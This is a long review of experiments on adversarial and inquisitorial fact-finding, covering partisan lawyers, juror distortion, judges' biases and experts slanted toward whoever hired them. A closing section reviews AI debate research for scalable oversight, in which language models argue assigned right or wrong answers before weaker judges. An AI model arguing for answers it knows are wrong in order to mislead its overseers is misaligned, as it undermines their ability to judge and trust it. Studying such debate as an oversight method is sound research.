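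The argument for adversarial search is much stronger when the first facts are unrepresentative for a reason other than chance. If the police interviewed only Zemp's friends, for example, a lawyer with a strong incentive to keep looking may correct that distortion. The experiment could not test this, because the experimenters fixed the proportion of favorable facts, and a student who searched longer just drew more facts from the same mixture.

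A 36-to-64 record still favors the stronger side, so a judge who follows the balance of the evidence will usually reach the same decision. The shift matters more when the standard of proof is high, which is why Lind and colleagues thought the adversarial arrangement best suited a policy of demanding overwhelming proof.

Diamond and Zeisel doubted that the extra effort would appear in practice. Each student had only one case to win or lose. A public defender with sixty files may seek a plea bargain in an unpromising case and spend the time on a client he can help. The weaker side would then get less investigation, and the evening-out might disappear or reverse. They suggested giving each subject a series of cases, which would be an easy change.

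Diamond and Zeisel also disagreed with Lind and colleagues about a smaller finding. Partisans passed on slightly more unfavorable facts when they thought the opponent was a partisan too. Lind and colleagues suspected that keen partisans had misread damaging facts as helpful ones, and the students who overestimated how much of the evidence favored them tended to pass on more damaging facts. *The Adversarial Bias*, a review from 2025, likewise argues that playing a partisan role skews how people see their own case. Diamond and Zeisel thought the students might have been prudent, like defence lawyers, who often ask their own client about his criminal record because it does less harm coming from them than from the prosecutor.

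### Parodies, and a better test

Diamond and Zeisel mainly object that the experimenters made the two procedures more different than they are in real courts. In their view, European courts are basically adversarial, since the lawyers on each side suggest most of the evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. They call some of the book's inquisitorial conditions "only parodies of the real world", such as one in which the judge learns everything by questioning the parties and decides for himself when he has heard enough. Finding that the adversarial version works better than such a procedure is little help in deciding whether to prefer an English court to a French one. The best arrangement could also lie between the extremes.

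Damaska complains of almost the opposite fault in the 1972 experiment, where the judges only listened in both versions. If an inquisitorial judge cannot question witnesses, the procedure keeps its disadvantages but loses its purpose. Both complaints can be fair because they concern different experiments, and in each, the inquisitorial procedure lacked something that real courts rely on.

Damaska proposed an experiment of his own. The researchers would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and list every fact a careful viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film. In half the trials, a judge would let each witness tell his story and then question him. In the other half, two lawyers would prepare their own witnesses and cross-examine each other's before a silent judge. Half the judges in each group would first see film clips that led them to expect guilt. Every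 judge would list his factual findings, and the researchers would check them against the film. They could also plant a lying witness to see how much he distorted the findings.

This design would separate reducing bias from finding the truth, which the 1972 experiment could not do. It would also include partisan lawyers' interviews with witnesses before trial, the step at which Damaska thought adversarial procedure does the most harm. A witness may sense what the lawyer hopes to hear, fill gaps in his memory to match, and sincerely remember it that way by the time of the trial. Sheppard and Vidmar found in 1980 that a lawyer's partisan role could slant the testimony of the witnesses he had interviewed.

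If each side has several witnesses, their slants may partly cancel. But if only the barman had a clear view, whichever lawyer talks to him first may slant the best evidence in the case. Cross-examination does little to correct this, because the barman believes what he is saying.

### Who knows the damaging fact?

Michael Block and colleagues (2000) ran an experiment with two parties, Mr. Right, who deserved to win, and Mr. Wrong. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled all the questioning and presentation, and a referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee asked all the questions and the parties were only witnesses.

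Which procedure worked better depended on what Mr. Right knew. When only Mr. Wrong had the information that would discredit him, the inquisitorial referee brought it out more often and decided more accurately. The adversarial procedure did better on both measures when Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding.

The dispute between the builder and the homeowner illustrates why this might happen. If the builder knows that he left out a waterproof layer and the homeowner has no idea, she will not know what to ask. A referee who goes through every stage of the job with the builder may discover the omission without having suspected it. But if the homeowner once heard a worker joke about the missing layer, she has a reason to press the builder and some idea of what to ask, and the referee has neither. Milgrom and Roberts's theorem assumes that each party knows all the relevant facts.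 The experiment suggests that a clue may be enough for an opponent to expose a hidden fact, but that without one, an opponent may be less likely to expose it than a curious official.

Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, looked at the disputes in which the decisive information never came out. Shin's theory favors the adversarial procedure when one party is better informed, because a judge can hold that party's silence against it. But in the experiment, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. The adversarial referees tended more to divide the money equally, much as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory predicts. Perhaps Shin's inference is too difficult for most people, since the referee has to work out what each party should have been able to prove and then rule against one of them for saying nothing.

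Splitting the difference is cautious, but it is seldom accurate when one party is wholly in the right. Suppose $10,000 is at stake in each such dispute. A referee who always awards half is wrong by $5,000 every time. A referee who picks a winner and is right in 70 per cent of disputes is wrong by $3,000 on average, though in the other 30 per cent he awards the full $10,000 to the wrong party.

### Two experts who both know the answer

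In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) avoided the problem of ground truth by using multiple-choice mathematics problems from an American college entrance test. Their 324 participants had a minute for each problem. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. A control group worked alone. The others first heard from two "experts", fellow participants who had seen the correct answer. One expert earned money whenever a listener answered correctly, and the other whenever a listener answered wrongly. The listeners knew this, but not which expert was which.

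In the simplest version, each expert could say only "a" or "b". According to standard theory, listeners should ignore such statements because they cannot tell the honest expert from the dishonest one. In other versions, Boudreau and McCubbins added penalties for lying, checks in which the experimenter replaced false statements with true ones, or an exchange of reasons. The table compares several of these versions with the control group. All changes are statistically reliable unless marked otherwise.

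| What the listeners heard | Change in chance of a correct answer | Extra earnings per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 14 points (borderline) | 6 cents (not reliable) |
| Bare statements, with a 50% chance of a check | 23 points | 1 cent (not reliable) |
| The same check, with a $1 fine if caught | 46 points | 19 cents |
| Bare statements, with a $1 fine for every lie | 51 points | 23 cents |
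| Bare statements, with a $15 fine for every lie | 56 points | 29 cents |
| Statements with reasons and replies | 44 points | 13 cents |

Boudreau and McCubbins's figures only weakly support their conclusion that competition by itself improves decisions. The benefit came from the occasions when both experts told the truth, even though one was paid to mislead listeners. On those occasions, the chance of a correct answer rose by 37 percentage points. Otherwise, competition alone had no reliable effect.

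The measure of correct answers also counts a blank as a failure. Someone who hears two experts and guesses instead of leaving a blank will get more answers right without earning more on average, because the gains and losses from guessing between two options cancel out. That may explain why bare statements, with or without an occasional check, increased correct answers more than earnings.

The fines worked very well, and a fine of $1 made experts about as truthful as a fine of $15. The dishonest expert earned 50 cents for each listener who made a mistake, so with eleven listeners he could make up to $5.50 by lying. But in those versions the experimenter knew about and punished every lie, which no court can do. The check with a 50 per cent chance of detection is more realistic, but it made the experts more truthful only when it was combined with a fine.

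Boudreau and McCubbins liken these checks to cross-examination, but a cross-examiner cannot replace a false answer with the true one. Listeners also made mistakes when their information was accurate. In an earlier experiment by Boudreau, they heard from a single expert whose statements the experimenter always verified, and they got only 83 per cent of the problems right.

The version with reasons comes closest to argument in court. Each expert had up to three turns to give a reason or answer the other's, choosing from a list of good and bad reasons or writing a new one. The listeners then read the transcript. The two experts always contradicted each other, so listeners could not rely on agreement between them, and trusting both experts less would not have helped. Listeners could do better only by learning something from the reasons, so doing better is evidence of sensitivity. It also gives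 Aristotle some support, at least on problems where a good reason lets listeners check the answer themselves.

However, the control group received no advice, so the experiment does not show that two opposed experts help more than a neutral tutor or a single expert who explains the problem. It also did not test an inquisitorial procedure, although Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that reformers need not advocate switching to one. Both experts had seen the answer, so the honest one was never in the position of Mr. Right without a clue.

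### Cross-examination and weak science

Courts often have to judge expert evidence that nobody in the courtroom can quickly check. American law relies on cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad science to jurors. To test these safeguards, researchers need to vary the quality of the evidence as well as the safeguard. Otherwise, if jurors believe an expert less after hearing from an opposing expert, researchers can't tell whether the jurors have become better at distinguishing strong evidence from weak or merely more sceptical of expert evidence in general.

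Suppose jurors accept 80 per cent of expert opinions, whether or not the science behind them is sound. An opposing expert who makes jurors more sensitive to the quality of the science might lead them to accept 75 per cent of sound opinions and 30 per cent of unsound ones. One who only makes them more sceptical might lead them to accept 50 per cent of both. Whether scepticism helps depends on how many of the opinions presented in court are sound. If four in five are sound, scepticism reduces the share of correct judgments from 68 to 50 per cent, while sensitivity raises it to 74 per cent. If only one in five is sound, scepticism raises the share from 32 to 50 per cent, and sensitivity raises it to 71 per cent.

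In 2008, Levett and Kovera had mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence, and varied how sound his research was. Some jurors also read testimony from an expert for the prosecution, who in one version explained the flaws in the defence expert's methods. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general and more likely to convict. He did not make them better at telling sound research from unsound, even when he explained those flaws.

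Professional judges may not do much better. Engel reports an experiment by Chorn and Kovera (2019) in which judges did not respond to differences in the validity and reliability of expert testimony. In other experiments he surveys, people did not measurably adjust their judgments when an expert explained the limits of his findings, and they treated weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. An honest expert who accurately reports a weak result may therefore hurt his side more than if he had not testified.

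Cross-examination is also largely ineffective as a safeguard against mistaken eyewitness identification, according to a 1997 review cited by Engel. A mistaken witness is usually sincere, so there may be no lie to expose, and he may be very sure of himself. A 2022 meta-analysis in Engel's survey found that mock jurors and others are substantially more likely to convict when an eyewitness sounds confident.

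These results are compatible with the gains from exchanged reasons in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment. Someone who reads a correct reason for an answer to a school mathematics problem can often work through it and see that it is right. But when one expert says that a study lacked a proper control group and another with similar qualifications says that this doesn't matter, a juror cannot judge for himself how important the flaw is.

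## Experiments on how judges, groups, advocates and experts reason

Fuller thought that a judge's provisional theory of a case hardens because he notices what confirms it. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo tested a similar idea on mock jurors, in experiments described in the American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001). They gave 126 students a file on an invented civil case and 122 others a file on a criminal one. The students first watched a 20-minute video that Wisconsin shows to prospective jurors, which told them not to reach hasty conclusions. As they read, they marked which party each piece of evidence favored, which verdict they leaned towards, and how confident they were that this verdict would win in the end.

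Three-quarters of the students distorted new evidence towards the side they already favored, as did 85 per cent of 148 prospective jurors whom Carlson and Russo recruited at a Wisconsin courthouse. Someone who rated evidence with random error and no bias would seem to favor the leading side about half the time, so these percentages are weaker evidence of bias than they look. But distortion also grew with the juror's confidence in the leading verdict, which random error alone would not produce. It was about twice as large among the prospective jurors as among the students.

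Distortion of this kind can do more harm than an ordinary prior bias, which enters the calculation only once. A judge who interprets each new fact in favor of whichever side is ahead also has a weighting bias, and its direction depends on who got ahead first. In the earlier record, twelve facts support the defendant and eight support the plaintiff, so a fair judge ends at 16 to 1 for the defendant. Suppose another judge also starts at even odds, but counts each fact as 2 if it supports the side he currently favors and as 1.5 if it goes against that side. If he hears the plaintiff's eight facts first, he reaches 256 to 1 for the plaintiff, and the defendant's twelve facts only reduce this to about 2 to 1. If he hears the defendant's facts first, he ends at about 160 to 1 for the defendant. Alternating the facts doesn't help, because whichever side goes first stays ahead throughout.

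Real jurors probably distort evidence less than this at the start of a case, since distortion was weaker when confidence was low. The 1972 courtroom experiment found that the last speaker had more influence, although distortion alone would favor the first. Something else, perhaps fresher memory, must have outweighed the distortion.

Carlson and Russo's results support Fuller's account of the problem more than his solution. Their jurors distorted the evidence even after reading the opening arguments. But the experiments did not test jurors who received a file prepared by a neutral official, so they cannot rule out that distortion would have been worse without opposing arguments. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reports that Carlson and Russo advised putting off any overall judgment for as long as possible. They also cited unpublished evidence that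 people can greatly reduce the distortion once they know about it. A general warning against haste is evidently not enough, because the jurors had already received one in the video.

### Does mixed evidence drive people apart?

Carlson and Russo's jurors started with no view of the case, but *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, studied people who already held strong opinions. The researchers recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. The two studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. Students on both sides thought the study supporting their own view was better. After reading both, supporters said they favored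 the death penalty more strongly, and opponents said they opposed it more strongly.

If mixed evidence usually had this effect, a biased judge who heard equally good cases from both sides would come away more biased than before.

Some of what the students did was reasonable. A person with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as someone who reads 400 degrees inside a refrigerator should suspect the thermometer. But two equally good studies with opposite results should not change anyone's confidence, and the students mistakenly treated the pair as further support for what they already believed.

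Later researchers have had trouble finding the polarisation itself. Lord and his colleagues had asked students how their views had changed, and people may not report this accurately. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues found that students again said they had become more extreme, but the views they stated before and after reading showed little sign of it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) reported three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People generally moved in the direction of the evidence they received, whichever side they had started on.

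So biased people may judge the evidence unfairly and still change their opinion in the direction it supports. But if supporters and opponents shift by about the same amount, they remain as far apart as before. This is roughly how a prior bias behaves under Bayes' rule. It is much more hopeful for trials than polarisation, though a survey respondent who reads a summary alone has less reason to defend an opinion than a juror who has already announced one to eleven others.

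### Whether legal training protects judges

Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie have tested many professional judges, who might be expected to do better than students. They usually give two groups of judges the same hypothetical case with one detail changed. *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2017) reviews this work.

Some of the tests had nothing to do with law. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. Florida trial judges averaged 1.23 right answers on three questions like this, and a group of administrative law judges averaged 1.33.

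In a more realistic test, administrative law judges decided how much to award a secretary whose employer had fired her after she complained about ethnic insults. All the judges read that she had seen a similar case on a television show. Half also read that the plaintiff in that case had won $415,300. The median award was $6,250 without the figure and $50,000 with it. When Wistrich and Rachlinski's team asked a group of appellate judges about the remark, all said it was inadmissible, and 87 per cent said that admitting it would have been harmless.

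Judges also have difficulty ignoring evidence that the law tells them to disregard. *The Psychology of Trial Judging* (Vidmar, 2011) describes a 1994 experiment by Landsman and Rakos in which judges and laypeople decided a claim about a dangerous product. Inadmissible information influenced both groups, even when they were instructed to disregard it. In experiments that Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski published in 2005, knowledge of an alleged rape victim's sexual history, or of a party's demand in settlement talks, affected judges who should have ignored it. But the judges did disregard the results of an unlawful search and an improperly obtained confession. Perhaps training helps judges disregard evidence under a particular rule they have applied many times, but doesn't make them better at disregarding information in general.

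Vidmar warns that such experiments may exaggerate the biases of real judges, who hear much more evidence and lawyers' arguments about what it means. The warning is fair, but whether those arguments reduce bias depends on what the lawyers can tell the judge. The secretary's employer could have objected that the television award was irrelevant, but the judges presumably knew that already. Suggesting a lower figure would probably have helped the employer more, although that figure might be just as irrelevant.

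Opposed argument can also introduce a bias. American federal courts hear certain injury claims only if more than $75,000 is at stake. In a 2001 experiment, Guthrie and his colleagues asked some judges to rule first on a defence argument that the case fell short of this minimum. Most of them rejected the argument, but they then awarded significantly less than judges who had never considered it.

### Why groups solve puzzles

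Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to decide whether to be persuaded by them. If so, it makes sense to be lazy about one's own arguments, since listeners will object to the bad ones, but careful about other people's, since a bad argument can mislead. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants gave reasons for their answers to logic problems, then assessed reasons that supposedly came from other participants. One set was really their own. Of those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong.

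The theory predicts that people reason much better when they argue with each other. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil found such an improvement on a well-known puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, because a 7 with a vowel behind it would break the rule. Most people choose the 4, which cannot break the rule, or forget the 7. Among students working alone, 9 per cent got the right answer, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six.

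Some groups must have worked out the answer during the discussion, because too few would have contained someone who could solve the puzzle alone. If each student has a 9 per cent chance of doing so, only about 40 per cent of groups this size would contain such a person.

The most confident member might also have persuaded the group, whether right or wrong. Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). They gave people working alone a written argument against the answer they had chosen, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many people with a wrong answer switched to the right one, and hardly anyone switched from right to wrong. The least confident were no more likely to switch than the most confident. In another experiment, with real groups, a member who had the right answer nearly always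 convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many of the people convinced this way could then solve a new problem of the same kind, so they had understood the argument.

These results are among the strongest in the literature for the view that truth has an advantage in argument. They also suggest that the advantage comes from arguments that listeners can check for themselves. Telling people that they are wrong does little. Wistrich and Rachlinski mention an experiment in which most undergraduates still answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball question after reading a hint that it was not 10 cents. If someone instead adds up the prices and gets $1.20, listeners can repeat the sum and don't have to trust anyone.

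Disputed evidence seldom allows such a check. Suppose one juror believes the barman who says he saw Adams stab Zemp, and another thinks he was too far away. Each may understand the other's reasons, but neither can settle the matter by calculation. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the side with a majority on a jury's first ballot won in about nine trials out of ten. The majority may usually have had the better case, but this is quite unlike the puzzle groups, in which one person who was right could persuade everyone else.

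Anyone in the puzzle groups who did not follow an argument could also say so at once and get a better explanation. Jurors cannot do this during a trial, and by the time they can question each other in the jury room, the lawyers have finished. This matters on Mercier and Sperber's theory, which says that people who start with lazy arguments improve them in response to objections. The members of the puzzle groups also really disagreed, and someone merely appointed to disagree may not have the same effect.

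Some trial questions do resemble puzzles. If a witness claims to have recognized a face by moonlight, and an almanac shows there was no moon that night, one juror can convince the rest. The experiments give good reason to expect opposed argument to work on questions like that, but much less reason to expect it to work on questions like whether the barman is honest.

### Advocates who convince themselves

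Mercier and Sperber's division of labor assumes that people on each side look for what supports them. This search may also change what they believe. In the early 1990s, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave students the same file on an ambiguous injury claim, assigned them at random to be the plaintiff or the defendant, and asked them to predict what a judge would award. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that the two sides' predictions differed widely. Each side also remembered more of the arguments that helped it and expected a judge to find those arguments better.

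These students played the parties, who had something to gain. Lawyers might stay more detached, especially since law schools spend years teaching them to see both sides. For *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) surveyed students after practice appeals at four American law schools. The students had been assigned to sides at random or close to it, yet they overwhelmingly thought that the law favored the side they had been told to argue. They had typically spent more than thirty hours on the case, so the effect might require weeks of work.

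Law students assigned to argue one side of a case became biased toward it in less than an hour. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise that 391 students did over six semesters. They worked in groups of three on a real insider-trading case, in which the government wanted the Supreme Court to restore a fund manager's conviction. One student argued for the government, one for the fund manager, and one played a justice. In most semesters they learned their roles in class, read for 15 to 30 minutes and argued for ten. They then predicted anonymously who would win.

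Half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20 per cent of the fund manager's lawyers and 40 per cent of the justices. The real Supreme Court had declined to hear the case, so there was no correct prediction. But because students were assigned to sides at random, the 30-point gap shows that the role changed what students believed. It need not have changed every student's belief, since the gap would be the same if 30 per cent always predicted a win for their own side and the rest were unaffected.

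In the last two semesters, half of the students read a reminder that they had been acting as advocates and were now being asked for a neutral opinion. The gap was 26 points among students who read the reminder, and 31 points among those who had learned their roles in class and saw no reminder. The first figure has a margin of error of 26 points either way, so the reminder may have narrowed the gap somewhat without Spamann being able to detect it.

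Other remedies have a mixed record. In an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner, an offer of 100 euros for an accurate prediction made no difference. Babcock and colleagues got rid of the bias in 1997 by having people write down the weaknesses of their own case. When Stark and Milyavsky tried this on 468 students from twelve law schools, it made predictions less biased but did not change what the students considered a fair settlement. It failed with practising lawyers working on their own cases, perhaps because they had too much invested in them.

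Self-persuasion can prevent settlements. Suppose that $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If both sides give the plaintiff an even chance of winning, the plaintiff should accept anything above $40,000 and the defendant should pay anything below $60,000, so they can settle. But if their estimates are 30 points apart, like those of Spamann's students, the plaintiff might put the chance at 65 per cent and the defendant at 35 per cent. The plaintiff would then want at least $55,000 and the defendant would pay no more than $45,000, so they would go to trial.

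Something like this seems to happen in practice. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says* reports on 481 American lawyers who named a minimum goal for a case they expected to go to trial. Of these, 44 per cent did worse than their minimum. Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61 per cent of plaintiffs and 24 per cent of defendants had turned down an offer better than the result. These refusals cost the plaintiffs $43,100 on average and the defendants $1,140,000. But some of them may have been good bets that failed. A plaintiff who turns down $50,000 for a 30 per cent chance of $300,000 will end up worse off seven times out of ten, although the gamble is worth $90,000 on average.

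It is less clear whether self-persuasion also harms the judge. He should ignore how convinced a hired lawyer sounds, and if he does, he loses nothing when the conviction is sincere. If he relies on sincerity, he may be easier to mislead, because a lawyer who believes his own case shows no doubt. But this need not favor either side if both lawyers have convinced themselves.

The effect on the lawyers' work probably matters more. Eigen and Listokin found that writing instructors rated the more overconfident students as worse advocates. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because weaker students are worse at judging cases. But a lawyer who cannot see the weaknesses in his case will not prepare for questions about them, and one who thinks he has already won has less reason to look for another witness. Both would leave the judge with a poorer record. However, a self-deceived lawyer may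 reveal something that a clear-sighted one would hide, and the most overconfident law students in the Adams experiment did tend to reveal more.

Self-persuasion is a more serious problem for reforms that depend on the lawyer's judgment, such as Frankel's duty of disclosure. An honest lawyer would try to disclose damaging evidence, but he would first have to recognize it as relevant, and after an hour on one side he may no longer be able to.

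### Experts who lean towards whoever hired them

Unlike a lawyer, an expert witness owes the court an impartial opinion, even though one party calls and pays him. In real cases, the two sides' experts often disagree, each in favor of the side that hired him. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, point out that this could happen because lawyers choose experts who already lean their way or because experts start to lean that way after a lawyer hires them.

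To separate the two, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard ways of scoring an offender's risk if they agreed to come back and score some files for pay. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the 108 who returned met for about fifteen minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same few files from old cases. Only four guessed that the job was not real, and the rest thought they were scoring part of a large set of sex offenders whom the state wanted to confine after their sentences.

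On a checklist for psychopathy, the prosecution's experts scored the same offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. Across all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs. According to Boccaccini, ordinary variation should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3 per cent of the time. A score of 30 is usually considered dangerously high, so six points can matter a good deal. The effect was smaller on the second instrument, which leaves less to the expert's judgment.

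Nobody had chosen these experts for their opinions, so the slant must have come from their belief that they worked for one side. When Murrie's team asked them about bias afterwards, they readily saw it in other people, but "almost nobody thought that it was their problem," as Murrie told Childress (2013) in *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?* Cross-examining such experts about their honesty will not expose the bias, because they are honest.

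Experts do not always favour the side that hires them. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes an experiment by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter, which suggests that experts favour their side more when the evidence is not blatantly flawed. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave an ambiguous child abuse case to 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany, with instructions from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ reliably, but those working for the defence picked out more evidence against the child than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. A structured method for comparing rival explanations did not help. Each side's instructions stressed the facts that helped it, so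 part of the difference may come from what the participants had read rather than from loyalty to a client.

### What two slanted experts leave the judge

If the experts give numbers, a judge may do better by averaging them than by relying on a single neutral expert. For example, a prosecution expert might score 1.5 points too high and a defence expert 1.5 too low, which gives the 3-point gap in Murrie's experiment. Every expert might also make a random error, typically of 3 points. Averaging the two opposed scores cancels the slants and reduces the typical error to about 2.1 points, compared with 3 for a single neutral expert. Averaging two neutral experts would work equally well, and would not depend on the slants being the same size.

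He cannot check whether that hope holds in a particular case. If all 3 points came from the prosecution's expert, the average would be systematically 1.5 points too high. A party that can afford to consult five experts and call the most favorable one adds a further slant. Other work by Murrie and Boccaccini, mentioned in Pacific Standard, suggests that jurors in these cases doubt the defence's experts more than the state's.

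Evidence from real cases suggests that the truth need not lie between the positions of opposing experts. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, had two independent raters score the files of 44 offenders about whom opposing experts had testified. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.95, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, but their agreement with the state's experts was only 0.29, and with the defence's experts 0.14. On average the raters gave higher scores than the experts did, so a judge who averaged the opposing experts' scores would have arrived at a lower score than the raters. But the raters worked only from files, whereas experts in such cases may also interview the offender, so the raters' scores can't be assumed to be correct.

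A judge cannot average the experts' answers when the question is whether a defendant was insane or whether a child is telling the truth. The judge must choose one expert or ignore both, and the earlier experiments with mock jurors found that an opposing expert tended to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence without making them better at telling strong evidence from weak. Professional judges may lack the knowledge to choose well. Vidmar cites a survey of 400 American state judges in which only 5 per cent could explain what it means for a scientific claim to be falsifiable, and 4 per cent clearly understood error rates.

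An exchange can be more useful if it shows the judge where the experts disagree. The psychopathy checklist has twenty items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, so a 3-point gap may come from only two or three items. If one expert missed an old conviction, the judge can look it up. But if the experts disagree about whether the offender's charm is superficial, the judge still has to choose between two people who both sincerely believe they are impartial.

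## Experiments with debates before judges who know less or start out wrong

Debate experiments use questions with known answers, whereas researchers usually cannot tell who is right when two forensic experts disagree about an offender. The experimenters assign one debater to the right answer and another to a wrong one, show the exchange to a judge who knows less than the debaters do, and count how often the judge picks the right answer.

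Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is typically wrong about half the time.

Researchers can also compare the judge's final answer with the one he gave before hearing anything, or with the answers of judges who saw the evidence but heard no arguments. If he improves on his first answer, he has learned something. If he does better than judges who heard a single adviser, adding an opponent helped. The arguing itself was useful only if he does better than judges who simply read the evidence.

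### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In the first experiments with human judges, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns about long stories, which the judges could skim under a time limit. Reading the debates did not make the judges more accurate.

Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges and let the debaters quote from it. When the debaters were people, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. More careful judges could apparently have avoided many of the mistakes made after debates, but not those made after consultancies. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and their human judges got as many as 88 per cent of the questions right. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

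Hiding the story from the judge makes it much easier for debate to help. A judge who has not read the story can only guess until a debater quotes from it, and each quotation provides evidence as well as an argument. These experiments therefore show that opposed debaters can pass on evidence to a judge who cannot get it otherwise, but not that debate would help a judge who had time to read the story.

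Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges and compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone. Debate did better than consultancy. But as Carro and colleagues point out, when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than the judge answering alone. It could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

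Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal (2026) help explain this. Carro and colleagues report that the three found debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate made no difference on code and logic problems where the critic had no such advantage. Mr. Right had the same difficulty in the earlier courtroom experiment when he had no clue.

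### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

The researchers in these experiments chose judges who lacked information, but did not select them for their opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead selected judges by their views on COVID-19, picking 34 people with mainstream views and 34 with sceptical ones from 650 they had surveyed. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In the debates, one copy of the language model GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. They argued over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either of them. In the consultancies, one copy argued for an assigned answer. Each session took about eleven minutes.

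Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser. The 10-point difference in final accuracy was statistically significant, but all 896 sessions came from 68 people, so the evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 per cent across the two topics.

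Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent for mainstream judges and from 62.0 to 69.0 for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as greatest for mainstream judges, because they compare debate with consultancy, in which judges hear a single adviser. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5. The 4.7-point advantage for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the difference between the groups.

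These judges may also not have been very biased on the questions they faced. The sceptics started only 2 points below the mainstream judges. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, which a firm believer in masks might reject and a sceptic might accept. A general opinion about COVID-19 therefore did not consistently push a judge towards wrong answers, unlike a belief that gamblers are usually guilty when most of the accused gamblers are innocent.

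### What the opponent changed

Rahman and colleagues report their results in enough detail to separate judges who began right from those who began wrong. The table shows the percentage of each group who ended with the right answer. It covers mainstream judges, whose answers changed most between the two procedures. The debate figures were calculated from the published percentages.

| What the judge heard | Began right | Began wrong |
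|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 91 | 78 |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 39 | 9 |
| A debate | 87 | 43 |

Debate protected judges who started out right, but it also made it harder to correct those who started out wrong. When a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, about 60 per cent of the judges who started out right changed their minds, compared with only 13 per cent after a debate. When a lone adviser argued for the right answer, 78 per cent of the judges who started out wrong were persuaded, compared with 43 per cent after a debate.

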